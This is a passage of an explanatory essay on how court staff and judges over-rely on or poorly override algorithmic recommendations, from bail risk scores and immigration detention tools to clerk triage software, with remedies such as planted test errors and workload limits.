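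These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the score. The tools probably explain part of the difference. The mid-Atlantic city built and tested its tool on local defendants, while Dane County used a national score that fitted its defendants poorly. The studies also define success differently. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases constant, so being too strict overall would not worsen a tool's result. The Dane County study counted unnecessary cash bail as an error, and the score made many such errors.

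People who overrode the algorithm well and people who overrode it badly did so at nearly the same rate. This is the most useful finding for a court with a triage tool, because a manager who saw two clerks each reject 5% of suggestions could not tell from that rate whether one was catching errors and the other creating them.

### Advice as protection from blame

People may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge will look careless if the recommendation was against release, but can cite the recommendation to defend the decision if it was for release.

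Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the consequences of mistakes for the judge. Describing this research in *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) notes that adding a recommendation changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same, so judges were responding to something besides new information.

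The protection matters most when the public is watching. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the judges faced re-election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so closer scrutiny made judges follow the advice more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

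*Risk Assessment as Policy* shows that American immigration officers deferred heavily to the tool they used to decide whom to detain. On 5 June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release, and it began recommending detention for many people whom the old version would have suggested releasing. Officers became only slightly more likely to override it, although they should have rejected its advice far more often if they had been assessing each case for themselves. Supervisors, who might have served as a second check, became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone.

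This kind of failure could easily happen in a court. If a software update made a triage tool stop marking a certain type of case as urgent, staff might notice only that there were fewer urgent cases. A court could guard against this by tracking how often the tool gives each label and investigating any sudden change, without relying on the people who approve the labels one by one.

### Four hundred suggestions in seven hours

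None of these studies tested clerks who have to approve suggested labels all day. Suppose a clerk has to review 400 suggestions in a seven-hour day without a break. That leaves 63 seconds for each one. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, 20 suggestions are wrong, and if the clerk catches half of them, 10 get through.

At 44 minutes per case, the time Brazil's Supreme Court gives for labelling by hand, the clerk could fully check about nine cases a day and would not reach the other 391.

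The clerk can also introduce errors. In this example, 380 suggestions are right. If the clerk wrongly changes ten of them, the day ends with ten missed errors and ten new ones, a total of 20, which is as many as if nobody had checked. The override rate would be 5%, the same as the tool's error rate, and a manager might take the match as proof of excellent checking.

Whether a clerk would catch half depends on the conditions, and older laboratory research suggests that court work combines several bad ones. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability was constant and about 80% when it varied. People whose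 only task was to watch the gauges did well either way.

A clerk's office resembles the difficult version of these experiments because the software is usually right and the clerk also has to answer the phone and deal with lawyers at the counter. The Florida deputy clerk whose wrong entry led to an arrest order was working in these conditions.

Rare errors are also harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reading legal filings is a different task, but someone who has just approved 50 correct labels in a row could likewise miss a wrong one.

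Courts can still have reason to prefer more accurate software, because fewer errors may get through even if the clerk misses most of them. If a better tool made errors in 1% of the 400 cases, it would give four wrong suggestions. If the clerk caught only one, three errors would get through instead of ten. But the clerk would have spent the whole day finding one mistake, and nearly all of the court's accuracy would come from the tool.

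Time pressure may also change which kinds of AI help work. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and different forms of AI help. Some forms were more useful under time pressure than without it, and people who tended to over-rely on AI used the help differently from others. A screen design that a court tests with unhurried volunteers may therefore work differently for hurried staff.

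### Does a duty to check make matters worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green draws a stronger conclusion from this kind of evidence. Green (2022) begins by arguing that people generally can't do what oversight policies require of them. In February 2025, Green named tight schedules and large caseloads among the reasons, according to the Ford School (2025) at the University of Michigan.

The second step concerns policies that require oversight anyway. The promise of a human check gives officials and the public a false sense of security, so agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have to justify. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it. On this view, a requirement that fails to catch errors is worse than no requirement, because it removes the pressure to fix or reject a bad tool.

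This is why Green would place the main safeguard before adoption, by making agencies prove that their oversight works and win democratic approval.

Brazil's Supreme Court illustrated the second step when it cited human supervision as a reason not to report regularly on Victor's failings. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in new policies, including the White House's national framework.

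One of several replies to Green is that people can sometimes oversee algorithms well. The Los Angeles students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and a tenth of the mid-Atlantic judges improved on their tool. This weakens the first step of Green's argument, but only for certain kinds of work. The students had quotes to check and up to ten minutes per file, and the city had no obvious way to identify its best judges in advance.

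Another reply is that oversight need not be the only safeguard. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), from the American digital rights group CDT, treats it as one of several standard practices for accountability. It recommends involving people in individual decisions and giving those affected, such as recipients of public benefits, a real say in decisions about AI. The second recommendation is close to Green's proposal, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

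A more serious objection is that refusing a tool doesn't remove the errors people already make. The Los Angeles court missed fatal defects without any AI. If an agency must prove that its oversight of software works, it seems fair to ask for similar proof about the staff who do the work now. Otherwise, a strict approval process could protect a bad manual system from a better alternative.

Institutions, like clerks, can ignore evidence. Dane County took the unusual step of running a randomised trial for two and a half years. But from 3 January 2020 it printed the score for every eligible defendant in custody, as *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) had announced. The final report came four years later and found no benefit. A democratic review would have helped only if it had made the county wait for the report.

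Green's argument is strongest against the most common arrangement in courts, where staff approve large numbers of suggestions and nobody measures what they miss. It is weaker where checking an answer is quick and someone has tested whether people do it well. A court can find out which situation it is in only by testing how well its staff check the suggestions.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

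One remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice, as some of the Brazilian judges do with drafts. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared screens that showed an AI answer and an explanation at once with screens that made people think first, for example by giving their own answer. Making people think first reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, but people liked those screens less, which may explain why software companies rarely build them.

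In triage, having reviewers decide before they see the tool's suggestion would use up most of the time the tool saves, so this approach is more practical for a small random share of cases. Dane County hid its score in half of all eligible cases, so a working court can hide a few suggestions a day.

A court can also put suggestions it knows are wrong into a clerk's queue and record how many the clerk catches. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested a related idea with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. Participants who saw the automatic aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although some risk of following wrong advice remained.

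The clerk with 400 suggestions would need about eight minutes a day to review eight planted errors. Over 20 working days, the court would have 160 results. If the clerk caught 80, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 42% and 58%. The court could then estimate how many real errors the clerk misses.

The planted errors would have to resemble the tool's real ones, because obvious mismatches are too easy to spot and would make the checking look better than it is. The software would also have to remove every planted label before it affected a case. Clerks should know about the practice in advance and be sure that their employer won't penalize them for a single miss. Otherwise, they may start looking for planted errors instead of reading the files.

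Planted errors also make it possible to try another remedy, telling people the right answer after each case. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites research showing that such feedback helps people judge their own accuracy and the AI's, and decide how to combine their judgment with the AI's. Court staff seldom receive it. A clerk who accepts a wrong label may never hear about the case again, and may take the silence as a sign that the label was right. With a planted error, the screen can show the correct answer a few seconds after the clerk decides.

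The simplest remedy is to limit how many suggestions one person reviews in a day. No known experiment has randomly assigned court staff different workloads and counted the software errors they missed. The Los Angeles study comes closest. Students without the assistant had up to ten minutes per file and rejected eight of the 11 files with fatal defects. The court's attorneys, who spend about four minutes per file, had rejected none of six such files. But the students also worked from an explicit checklist, which may have helped as much as the extra time.

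A limit of 100 suggestions a day would give the clerk just over four minutes for each, and the court would need four clerks instead of one. A court that can't pay for the extra clerks has to decide what happens to the other 300. If they wait, the backlog grows. If they take effect anyway, the court should record them as unreviewed, so that nobody later assumes a person checked them.
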